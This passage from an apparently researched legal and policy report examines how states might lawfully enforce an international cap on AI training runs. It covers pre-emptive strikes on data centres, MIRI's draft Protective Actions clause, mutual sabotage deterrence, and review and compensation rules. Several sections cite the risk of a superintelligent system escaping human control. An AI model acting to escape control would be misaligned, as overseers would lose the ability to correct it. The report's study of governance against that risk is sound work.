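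The wording of Article 51 suggests that a state must wait to be attacked. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, notes that lawyers widely accept force against an imminent attack but disagree about what "imminent" means. The strict test goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such a raid could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The threat from an unfinished model would hardly meet that test, because its owner would still have to complete it and use it against someone.

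A looser test allows force when the defender is about to lose its last chance to prevent the attack. This could justify a strike on the second day of a three-day run, or the bombing of a chip factory a year earlier if the defender expected to lose track of the chips once they left. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, accepted self-defence against imminent threats but wanted the Security Council to deal with more distant ones.

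In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering ordinary, lawful research, but a treaty breach would not change their conclusion much, because breaking a promise does not in itself make an attack more imminent.

### Sabotage short of force

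Sabotage does not always count as a use of force. Lawyers usually compare an operation's scale and effects with those of conventional weapons, so a cyberattack that set a data centre on fire would probably count. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is a harder case. Many lawyers call it a use of force, but Corn and Jensen point out that no state has done so. They doubt that corrupting a model's training data would count, since the building and the chips would remain intact. France, however, has said that even an operation without physical effects might be a use of force.

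Below that threshold, the main limit is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other is free to decide. Corn and Jensen think much depends on the operation's purpose. Damaging a data set may be lawful, but perhaps not if the aim is to dictate the other state's policy.

An agreed cap would make some sabotage easier to defend. A state that has accepted the cap cannot easily claim that the size of its training runs is a purely domestic matter. Breaching the cap would also be the prior wrongful act that a countermeasure requires, and an injured state could argue that reversible interference with the training run that broke the cap met the other conditions. It could not use that argument for an operation that destroyed the hardware.

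The victim's right to respond with force is also uncertain. The ICJ held in its Nicaragua judgment that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, so a state whose chips a rival had destroyed might have no such right. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful force. The two governments most likely to be involved could therefore disagree about whether the first act of sabotage entitled the victim to respond with force.

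### When the host is unwilling or unable

A company or criminal group may carry out the prohibited run without its government's involvement. Some states claim they may use force against such a group without the host state's consent if that state is unwilling or unable to stop it. Turkey reasoned this way in 1996 about fighters in northern Iraq, and the United States did so after killing Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Other governments, including Mexico and Brazil, have questioned the doctrine, which the UN Charter does not mention.

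Even its supporters require the group to have carried out an armed attack or be about to. Training a model is not an armed attack, however much compute a start-up uses.

Terranova worries most about poor countries, because a government without AI specialists or suitable equipment could often be called unable to deal with a dangerous system and so lose its protection through no fault of its own. She would remove the word "unable" from the doctrine. That change would work well for a compute cap, because a host that wants to stop a run but lacks the means can invite foreign engineers to switch off the cluster, and they would not need the doctrine if they had the host's consent.

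### What Article XII allows

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, called for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement puts that idea into treaty form. Any party may take Protective Actions without a prior vote if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's main restrictions, or imminently intends to. The target can be a party, a state that never joined, or one that has left. MIRI explains that a withdrawing state would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and could still face Protective Actions later if it raced towards superintelligence.

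The trigger is broad because the draft assumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. An unapproved run at a fiftieth of the cap might therefore meet it, and only the requirement that an action be necessary and proportionate would then protect the data centre running it from attack. The standard of proof is also barely higher for an air strike, which needs "credible evidence", than for a challenge inspection, which needs "credible information".

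Article XII does contain real safeguards, though each has a gap:

| Safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|
| Other approaches come first, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council | The acting state may skip them in an emergency, and decides for itself whether there is one |
| A public statement gives the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping | The statement need not include the evidence |
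| The action may not serve as a pretext for conquest, regime change, resource extraction or wider military aims | The list omits gaining a commercial or technical lead in AI |
| The acting state minimises harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical" | This is looser than the laws of war, which would still apply |

In the version with an international agency, printed in Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It*, the milder steps "shall" come first, with the same exception for emergencies.

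Parties also promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. The promise would help most when the attacked government privately accepts that its developer went too far. A government that disputes the evidence will deny that the attack was measured, and nobody can rule on that until the review.

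Scher and colleagues accept that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken. They make it explicit because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and that a government is less likely to miscalculate if it knows what will happen. Writing the power down also lets the drafters limit it. They add that no agreement could stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. That is true, but a treaty that approves such action in advance makes it politically easier and gives the acting state a legal argument it would otherwise lack.

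### Whether parties can sign away the ban

The strongest legal basis for Article XII is consent. If a state agrees to a foreign operation on its territory, the operation is not force against that state. A few treaties give such consent in advance. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, if the Union's Assembly decides to. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee reserved a right of "action" in Cyprus to Britain, Greece and Turkey. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. Many lawyers deny that "action" included force.

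Article XII resembles the Cypriot treaty more than the African one because it lets one state decide. Its parties promise not to construe a proper Protective Action as aggression. This is a promise about how to describe an attack, and the article never explicitly states that parties consent to attacks on their own territory.

A clearer text would still face two difficulties. First, the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, so a treaty that conflicts with it is void, and under Article 103 the UN Charter prevails over other agreements. Consent to a narrow, specified operation probably does not conflict with the ban, but a standing permission for any party to bomb any other might well. Second, the host state could withdraw its consent. In 2005 the ICJ held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had been free to withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops at any time and without formality. That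 consent was informal, and a treaty commitment might bind a state more firmly, but a government shielding its developer would still announce that it no longer agreed.

Drafters could reduce both problems by asking for less. Each party might consent in advance to let unarmed inspectors disconnect the power at a declared data centre after a technical finding. Most parties could probably accept that, and a later refusal would be a clear breach.

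The parties cannot waive a non-party's rights, so Article XII provides no legal basis for attacking one. Such an attack would have to rest on self-defence or a Security Council decision. The draft includes the view that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive self-defence. The parties may hold one another to that view, but they cannot change the meaning of Article 51 for everyone else. A non-party is also not bound by the promise of no reprisals, so it could defend itself and ask its allies for help.

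### Rivals that threaten each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The scheme has no authorising body. The paper models it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Rivals' responses escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and eventually to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

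MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises it, is that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore stop it by force. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the recommendation in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that stabilising measures could turn the impulse towards sabotage into a system of deterrence.

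If deterrence worked, the threat of attack might be enough without an actual attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments could restrain their own developers to avoid provoking an attack, as long as each side could see and disrupt what the other was doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that mutual deterrence slows both sides. In an ordinary race, each side tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

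Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that publicly warns it will bomb a rival's data centre therefore breaches the Charter, unless the strike would be valid self-defence. A threat of cyber sabotage that would not amount to force does not breach Article 2(4), though it may still be coercion.

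MAIM also has practical weaknesses. MIRI tests it against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first is that nobody can take the unwanted step without crossing a line that others can monitor. Hendrycks gives fully automated AI research, by thousands of AI systems at once, as an example of such a line. He expects this to take months and be visible from outside, but others think it could go too fast for a rival to respond. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is only credible if rivals can already see the activity they are threatening to punish.

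In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford questions whether losing the race would be as dangerous as the forecast assumes. A state that fell behind could steal its rival's models, and could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible deterrent. If so, losing would be bad but survivable, and starting a war to avoid it would make little sense.

Better defences could also make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learn to protect their systems against spies and hackers, rivals will be able to threaten only missile strikes. Each side would then have to choose between doing nothing and committing an act of war.

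An agreed cap would answer some of these objections. MIRI recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can observe more. A FLOP limit backed by inspections is such a line. But once states have negotiated the limit and the inspections, they have much less reason to let each government decide alone how to respond to a breach.

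### A collective switch with missiles in reserve

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, is meant to combine the two approaches. States would move most frontier computing power into a few monitored sites under a new international organisation. The organisation could punish violations by restricting access first to its most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Each harsher step would require more members to agree.

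Member states would have a separate power to stop dangerous projects through off-switches in the hardware. About 30 per cent of them would have to act together to use it, although the proposal leaves the exact figure open. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a site on its own authority. This is meant as a check on the organisation itself, in case one government or faction captures it. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties.

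The 30 per cent rule compares well with most of the voting rules discussed earlier. Among five members it would require two votes, a threshold that stopped nearly every real breach and wrongly punished few complying states in the example of the five judges. The members would have agreed to the switch when they joined, so using it would raise few problems under the Charter. The attack has neither advantage. If any of the five judges may act alone, wrongful punishment becomes about ten times as common, and here the punishment is a missile strike. A government would probably be more careful about launching missiles than about voting for a freeze, which would make mistakes rarer, but it would also be the only judge of whether the organisation had been captured.

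Part of the strategy is meant to bring reluctant states into the agreement. France, Britain and other willing governments would announce in advance that they might intervene against advanced AI development outside a cooperative framework, but would keep the threshold vague. The proposal presents this as a warning and pairs it with an offer to cooperate. Under the law of treaties, however, an agreement is void if one side obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. A state that joined under such pressure could later claim that it was never bound, which would be a poor foundation for a permanent organisation. The proposal includes the caveat that the approach might do more harm than good.

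### The case for acting first

Supporters of these proposals start from the possibility that one mistake could kill everyone. MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could make every other state's restraint worthless. States injured by a treaty breach can usually demand reparation afterwards, but if a superintelligent system escaped control, there might be nobody left to do so.

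The argument for acting without prior authorisation is stronger because approval may come too late. A large cluster can finish a prohibited run before inspectors enter the building, and an accused great power can block the Security Council indefinitely. A state that had convincing evidence early in the run would have to choose between acting alone and letting the run finish. A rule that always required prior approval would forbid it to act.

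A firm commitment to act might also make action unnecessary. The If Anyone Builds It page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* describes a scenario in which the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and several other powers believe their own survival depends on the ban and say plainly that they will defend themselves. Even a leader who thought they were wrong about the danger would probably not test them. The same page concedes that a state might still take the gamble if it believed it had a 95 per cent chance of gaining wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

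A rough calculation shows how strong the argument is and what it depends on. Let p be the chance that the run would otherwise end in human extinction, e the chance that an attack prevents this, and r the chance that the attack leads to a nuclear war. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. With about 8 billion people alive, and leaving aside those killed in the attack itself, attacking saves lives on average only if:

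8 × p × e > 5 × r

If r is 1 per cent and the attack is certain to work, p has to exceed about 0.6 per cent. If the attack has only a one in four chance of preventing the disaster, p has to exceed 2.5 per cent. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a lower threshold.

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from all future AI at around 10 per cent. A risk that high would pass either test, but p is the risk from one run. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, four times their proposed cap, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the cap. Neither model has caused human extinction, so a run of similar size that breached the cap would have to be far more dangerous than those two to justify an attack on a nuclear power.

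They would reply that a training run of a given size becomes more dangerous over time. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, so after three years a run at the cap could match one that takes 27 times as much compute today. The cap is deliberately low because nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. That is a good reason to stop a breach early by peaceful means, but a much weaker reason to treat every breach as if extinction were imminent.

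### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel called the attack self-defence against a future Iraqi nuclear bomb, and argued that it had to strike at once because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city. The attack was brief, aimed at a single site and followed years of diplomacy, so it would have met several of the conditions in Article XII.

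The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack twelve days later in Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. Iraq was a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had inspected its nuclear facilities without reporting a breach. The Council called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It did not impose sanctions, so the condemnation had few consequences for Israel.

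Historians disagree about the strike's effect. It removed one possible source of plutonium, but Iraq then greatly expanded a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack on a declared data centre could also lead to concealment, because a government that expects rivals to use declared locations for targeting will want to hide its next cluster.

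A later attack went better for the attacker. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA afterwards concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it, and few governments protested. But the building was secret and the project small, whereas Iraq had the money and scientists to start again, and the United States and China have plenty of both.

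### Iran, 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States joined nine days later. That finding did not authorise either attack. The United States told the Security Council it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. The case for self-defence was weak on the strict test of imminence. American intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although its stock of enriched uranium was unusually large.

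If Anyone Builds It cites the American strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues include both countries' strikes among their precedents. The strikes show what powerful states do, but they are much less useful as precedents for what the law allows, because the Council neither authorised nor condemned them and one of the attackers held a veto.

Estimates of the damage varied widely. President Trump said that the sites had been obliterated. In an early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the programme had been delayed by only months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American air base in Qatar. It then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors lost access to its enriched uranium, leaving the attackers with much less information about the programme.

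Scher and colleagues also cite a similar, earlier case in Iraq. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed the country in Operation Desert Fox after it obstructed UN inspectors. The inspectors left before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. While they were away, outside governments formed the mistaken beliefs about Iraqi weapons that led to the 2003 invasion.

### How much time an attack buys

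A data centre is easier to replace than a uranium plant. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the supply of new chips untouched. The country would regain its original stock within about 11 months. Its leading developer, whose recovery matters most, could recover sooner if the country gave it all the surviving chips. An attacker could extend the delay by attacking chip factories, but many of those are in Taiwan and South Korea, which may not have broken any rule.

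Cyberattacks also have limits. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers can restore a copy of a model saved before the sabotage. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. The games were few, and the players may have been too cautious or too optimistic, but the results are consistent with Stuxnet's limited effect.

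Supporters can answer that a year's delay may be enough. It might allow inspectors to enter, safety researchers to catch up or two frightened governments to sign an agreement. Whether it does depends on how the attacked government responds. A government that has just lost its largest data centres to a rival's attack is more likely to race in secret than to negotiate, unless the attacker makes a credible offer at the same time.

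### Mistakes, pretexts and retaliation

In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which had supplied a large share of the country's medicines. The US government believed the factory was involved in making chemical weapons and relied heavily on a soil sample, but no independent investigation confirmed its involvement. It would be similarly hard to tell whether the chips in a data centre were training a prohibited model or running software for hospitals and banks.

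Governments also misuse defensive language. Terranova records that apartheid South Africa wrote to the Security Council in 1980 to justify "protective action" against fighters based in Zambia. MIRI's draft uses almost exactly the same term. In AI the pretext would probably be subtler. A state whose companies are falling behind gains from any delay to their leading competitor, and it may sincerely believe evidence that a neutral state would doubt.

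Retaliation is the hardest risk to estimate. Defenders of deterrence argue that a limited attack on a data centre need not provoke a nuclear response, because Ukraine has struck targets deep inside Russia without provoking one. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, and neither side believed that the targets would decide who dominated the world. If a government thinks its AI project is essential to its survival, as MAIM assumes, it may regard an attack on the project as a threat to its survival.

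### Requiring a second state

A treaty could keep an emergency power but require a second state, with its own evidence, to agree before anyone disables a cluster, so that no government decides alone. As with the coalition's two founders, requiring two independent judgements would make wrongful action rare, but more real breaches would go unstopped. Two governments can confer within hours, so the requirement would rarely cause a delay that mattered.

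The second state should not be a close ally that relies on the first state's intelligence, and neither state should have a leading developer that stands to gain. Few states would meet both conditions and have good satellites or spies, so the treaty would need to name several such states in advance and give them access to the inspectors' data.

Their agreement could trigger only measures the parties had already consented to, such as disconnecting a site's power or letting its chips' licences lapse. It would not make an air strike lawful. A government that bombed a data centre without consent, Security Council approval or an imminent attack to repel would still breach the UN Charter, and could only hope that other states would forgive it once they had seen the evidence.

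## Reviewing and ending enforcement measures

The UN Security Council's 1990 embargo on Iraq had no end date. Lifting it required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto, and the embargo lasted until May 2003. In 1991 the Council had promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq disarmed, but by 1997 the American government was saying disarmament would not be enough. That gave Iraq less reason to cooperate with inspectors.

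An authorisation against an AI developer should state a condition for ending the measure that inspectors can confirm, and who certifies that it has been met. Nobody can prove that no copy of a model's weights exists anywhere, so an embargo that lasted until the developer proved this would never end. A workable condition would be that the developer deletes every copy at its declared sites and accounts for any transfers and for its use of chip time. The secretariat could certify this within, say, five days.

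The authorisation also needs an expiry date, after which the measure lapses unless the council renews it. This means the council has to review the measure even if the developer has not complied, or has complied but cannot prove it.

### The vote to continue

Suppose the five council members from the earlier example review a measure already in force. As before, each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a breach that continues and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a breach continues when it has ended.

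| Rule | Measure continues after the breach has ended | Measure ends while the breach continues |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to lift it | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| All five must agree to renew it | 0.00003% | 67.2% |
| A majority decides | 0.12% | 5.8% |

These figures assume honest members. If lifting a measure requires consensus, one hostile state can keep it in place indefinitely, and if renewal requires consensus, one ally of the offender can end it. The European Union has the second problem with its sanctions on Russia, which members must renew unanimously every six months. Hungary repeatedly used the deadlines to bargain. In December 2025 the other governments kept Russia's central bank assets frozen without six-monthly votes by using an emergency power that needs only a qualified majority.

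A majority rule avoids both problems, but each additional vote is another chance to end a justified freeze by mistake. If the council voted on such a freeze every ten days for four months, and members' mistakes at each vote were independent of their earlier ones, the freeze would have only a 49 per cent chance of surviving all 12 votes. Real members would remember the earlier evidence, so the true chance would be higher. It still makes sense to lengthen the time between votes as the evidence improves, perhaps from ten days to two months once inspectors have confirmed the breach.

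### Three ways to end a Protective Action

The MIRI draft sets no expiry date for Protective Actions, the sabotage, seizures and attacks that Article XII lets a party begin alone. Instead, an action must stop "without delay" when any one of three things happens:

- the coalition certifies that the prohibited activities have ceased;
- the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chip clusters or other assets for building superintelligence, possibly with safeguards against further research;
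- the acting state tells the secretariat that it has determined the threat has abated.

Only the first two can restrain a state that wants to continue enforcement, and the draft does not specify which coalition organ issues the certificate. Either founder can block both organs, so the United States could attack a data centre and then block the certificate that would oblige it to stop. The target could still give up its chips, but that is much harsher than ending one training run, and the draft does not specify who would verify the surrender.

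Another paragraph of the article ends the action when the coalition verifies "that the threat no longer exists". This test differs from certifying that the activities have ended, because a developer that has stopped training may still hold the finished weights. In the version published by If Anyone Builds It, this paragraph also gives the verifying body a different name from the agency that certifies the end of the activities, probably through a drafting slip. The drafters should choose one test and assign certification to a body that the acting state cannot veto.

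### Review after the damage

The Executive Council must review every Protective Action. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond to the state responsible as it would to any breach, with measures ranging from calling for sanctions to recommending Protective Actions. A state that carries out a wrongful attack could therefore be attacked in response. These powers do not include ordering compensation for the victim.

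Scher and colleagues also provide a disputes procedure that lets any party complain about misuse, but the founders' vetoes would protect the United States and China from any penalty for their own attacks. The agency version is better because it has no vetoes. Its Council also reports each review to a conference of all the parties. Neither version sets a deadline.

A review can lift a freeze on a developer's assets, but it can do little once the developer's hardware has been destroyed. In 1998, American missiles destroyed Al-Shifa, a medicine factory in Sudan. The United States also froze the bank accounts of the factory's owner, Salah Idris. He sued, and in May 1999 the government released the money. He never received compensation for the factory. American courts dismissed his claims, the last of them in 2010, because judges would not review the president's decision to strike.

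An attack can also destroy the evidence, because the logs that would show what the chips were doing are often in the same building. A treaty could require the acting state to submit its evidence under seal to the secretariat before doing anything irreversible. Reviewers would then know what evidence the state had relied on at the time, and the state could not improve its case afterwards.

The reviewers should also have taken no part in the decision. A government that supplied the intelligence or joined the attack will find it hard to conclude that it helped destroy a hospital's computers by mistake. The panel of three jurists suggested earlier for disputed triggers could also carry out the review, if none of them came from a state involved in the measure.

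Review still has some value after an irreversible measure. It can establish who owes money, and a government that expects a review may check its evidence more carefully. But review cannot replace a decision made beforehand by someone other than that government, so the less reversible a measure is, the more of the scrutiny has to happen before it is taken.

### Reasons and a hearing

A wrongly accused developer needs to know what it has allegedly done, and European judges have worked out in detail what that requires. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda. UN members had to freeze the funds of everyone on the list, and the European Community did so by regulation. When Kadi challenged the regulation, a lower court held that it had almost no power to review it, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties.

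The higher court, the Court of Justice of the European Communities, disagreed on 3 September 2008 (*The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds*, 2008). It held that European courts must review every European measure against fundamental rights, even one that carries out a Security Council decision. The review concerned only the European regulation, so the UN resolution remained binding in international law.

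The court accepted that the authorities did not have to give Kadi reasons or a hearing before they froze his money, because a warning would have let him move it. But they had to give him the grounds as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could challenge them. They never told him what the evidence against him was, and the regulation provided no procedure for doing so. The court held that this violated his right to defend himself, and also his right to property, because he could not put his case to anyone.

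The court left the freeze on Kadi's money in place for up to three months while the authorities corrected their procedure, because he might otherwise have put the money out of reach and the freeze might still have proved justified. The authorities sent Kadi a summary of reasons and kept him on the list. The UN committee removed him in October 2012, eleven years after listing him. In July 2013 the court held that the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations.

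An AI council could follow the same sequence. It could stop a cluster without warning, because a warned developer might copy the weights elsewhere. It could then send the developer its reasons within a day. The UN notifies the state where a listed person is thought to live within three working days of publication, according to the Charity & Security Network. If those days span a weekend, notice could take five days, which is half of a ten-day freeze. To protect secret sources, the council could show the evidence to a lawyer with security clearance, who would argue for the developer without telling it the details.

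A council that omits these steps may lose the governments that enforce its measures. If it orders a ban on selling cloud computing to a developer and a European court annuls the regulation that applies the ban, European governments must either defy their own court or breach the AI agreement. The developer could then buy computing power in Europe but not elsewhere.

### An independent reviewer

The Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009, partly in response to Kadi's case. The United Nations' *For Future Petitioners* explains that a person or organisation on the Islamic State and al-Qaeda list can apply directly for removal, without needing a lawyer. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, puts the case to the applicant and recommends to the sanctions committee whether to keep the name on the list.

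Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work*, the committee normally decides by consensus on both listing and removal, so any one member can keep a name on the list. But if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end after 60 days unless every member agrees to keep them. A member that disagrees can ask for the matter to go to the Security Council. The United Nations reported that, by 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

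By then the committee had decided 102 cases through this process and granted 71 of the requests (United Nations, 2024). Some of the original listings may have been correct when they were made, because the Ombudsperson asks whether the information justifies a listing today, and some applicants had left the groups concerned. Still, many people would probably have stayed on the list without an outsider to reopen their cases. The process remains in use, and the UN Security Council (2025) announced another removal in June 2025.

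The Ombudsperson's office depends on governments to share their intelligence. It serves only this one list, so it could not help an AI developer that the Security Council put on a different sanctions list. The first two stages of its review alone can take six months. A reviewer of AI enforcement measures could give a provisional opinion before a ten-day freeze expires and a full one within about 60 days. As with the Ombudsperson, a recommendation to lift the measure should take effect unless the council votes to keep it.

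### Who pays for a mistake

At the price and lifespan assumed earlier, ten idle days cost the owner of 10,000 H100s about $2.1 million. Destroying those chips when new would cost the owner about 146 times as much. A modest levy on every large developer could fund compensation for mistaken freezes. A state that orders an attack should itself pay for the damage, because a shared fund would make attacking cheaper for it.

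The treaty has to create this right to payment, since a developer can rarely sue an international organisation. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN has legal immunity.

Foreign owners of data centres may also be able to challenge enforcement measures under investment treaties. Governments have at least 2,608 of these treaties in force, according to Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), and many let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host state before international arbitrators. Investors usually claim that the state took their investment without compensation or treated them unfairly. Loans, leases and grid connections may count as investments, as well as the building itself. Quinn Emanuel is a law firm with an interest in bringing such claims, but it warns that each claimant must show that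 a treaty covers its investment, and that restructuring a company after a dispute becomes foreseeable may count as an abuse.

Investment treaties protect an investor only against the state where the investment is. If China switched off an American-owned cluster on its territory, the owner would need an investment treaty between the United States and China to bring a claim under, and the two countries have none. If another state bombed the cluster, the owner would normally have no claim against the attacker under an investment treaty.

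Arbitrators usually award money to a successful claimant and seldom order a government to reverse its decision. The award may also be much smaller than the claim. After protests, Peru revoked a decree that the Canadian company Bear Creek needed for a silver mine. In 2017 arbitrators found an unlawful taking, but they awarded about $18 million, roughly what the company had spent, instead of the $522 million it wanted for the mine's future value. A developer whose data centre was still under construction might likewise recover only about what it had spent.

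Investment claims can weaken even justified enforcement, because a small host state that obeys the AI council may have to defend itself against a very rich investor. The state could argue that a proportionate security measure is lawful, and many treaties contain an exception for such measures. The parties to an AI agreement could also promise to reimburse a host state that loses a claim because it carried out a valid order.

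### Leaving to escape enforcement

A state under investigation might leave the agreement, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal would end its future duties but not its responsibility for earlier breaches. In March 2018 the Philippines gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court, a month after the prosecutor began to examine killings in the country's campaign against drugs. It left a year later, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before then, and in March 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant.

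Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdraws loses a great deal and remains exposed to Protective Actions. It may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must move all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, under control that the Executive Council has approved, or make them permanently inoperable.

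Scher and colleagues worry that one state's departure could start a race in which others follow. They chose a long notice period to give the departing state time to dismantle its equipment, which should make an attack on it less necessary. They acknowledge that these duties exceed any they could readily find in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice.

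Finke recommends a withdrawal period of four months because he worries more about a country that never joined. In his scenario, an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. Members then need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, although the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre would take 12. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers compared. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

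The two periods follow from different assumptions about enforcement. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably stop an outsider, so they must be able to compete with it. Scher and colleagues expect members to stop the outsider, by force if necessary, so no member should need to leave. If members failed to stop it, one that gave notice on the day construction began could be eight months behind the outsider, with its own chips dismantled. Under Finke's shorter period, a state that wanted to race could prepare in secret and be free of the limit within four months.

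The draft's conditions for withdrawal may also be too harsh to work. A government prepared to give up its chips and chip factories would have little reason to leave, while one that wanted to race would probably keep its equipment and break the agreement. Article XV also leaves a founder's veto in place during the notice year, so the United States or China could block any response while it prepared to leave.

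A modest rule would be easier to defend. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a departing state bound if it is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends. An AI agreement could similarly keep a departing state bound while a complaint against it is pending, but for no more than six months. This limit would prevent rivals from filing complaint after complaint to stop the state from leaving. The state could not vote on the complaint while it was pending.

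If a state cancels its notice, the full notice period should also apply when it next gives notice. In 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. When it resumed its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that it had to wait only the remaining day.

A fixed term releases every party at the same time. Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years, with a possible two-year extension if the parties cannot yet agree on conditions for relaxing the limit. Everyone would know the end date, but developers could prepare to start racing the day after it. If the extension required every party's agreement, any one state could end the limit for all by refusing.

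### A checklist for authorisation

If any of the first five items is missing, the measure lacks valid collective authorisation, and each participating state must justify the measure under the rules for acting alone. Failures on later items leave the authorisation open to challenge.

1. **Limit.** The limit was in force when the conduct took place, and the accused state had accepted it.
2. **Finding.** Somebody other than the accuser established the facts, to a standard that rises with the harshness of the measure.
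3. **Responsibility.** The decision explains why the state answers for the developer, or cites a rule that applies to the developer directly.
4. **Power.** The treaty or the UN Charter gives this body authority over this kind of measure and this target. Force meets the Charter's separate conditions.
5. **Vote.** Enough eligible members agreed, and nobody voted whom the rules exclude.
6. **Scope.** The order names the developer, the sites or services, and the states that may or must act. It leaves lawful uses alone as far as possible.
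7. **Other promises.** Each participating state has checked its trade, investment and service agreements and has a legal ground for any promise it will break.
8. **Preservation.** The operator keeps the logs and the weights, and anyone planning an irreversible step lodges the evidence first.
9. **Reasons.** The developer receives the grounds promptly, with enough of the evidence to answer them.
10. **Review.** People who took no part in the decision can suspend or end the measure by a fixed date.
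11. **Compensation.** The order identifies who pays if the finding proves wrong.
12. **Withdrawal.** The measure and the complaint continue if the accused state gives notice that it is leaving.
13. **End.** The order states the condition for lifting, who certifies it, the expiry date and the vote needed for renewal. Once the condition is met, the participating states restore trade, access or power without another vote.
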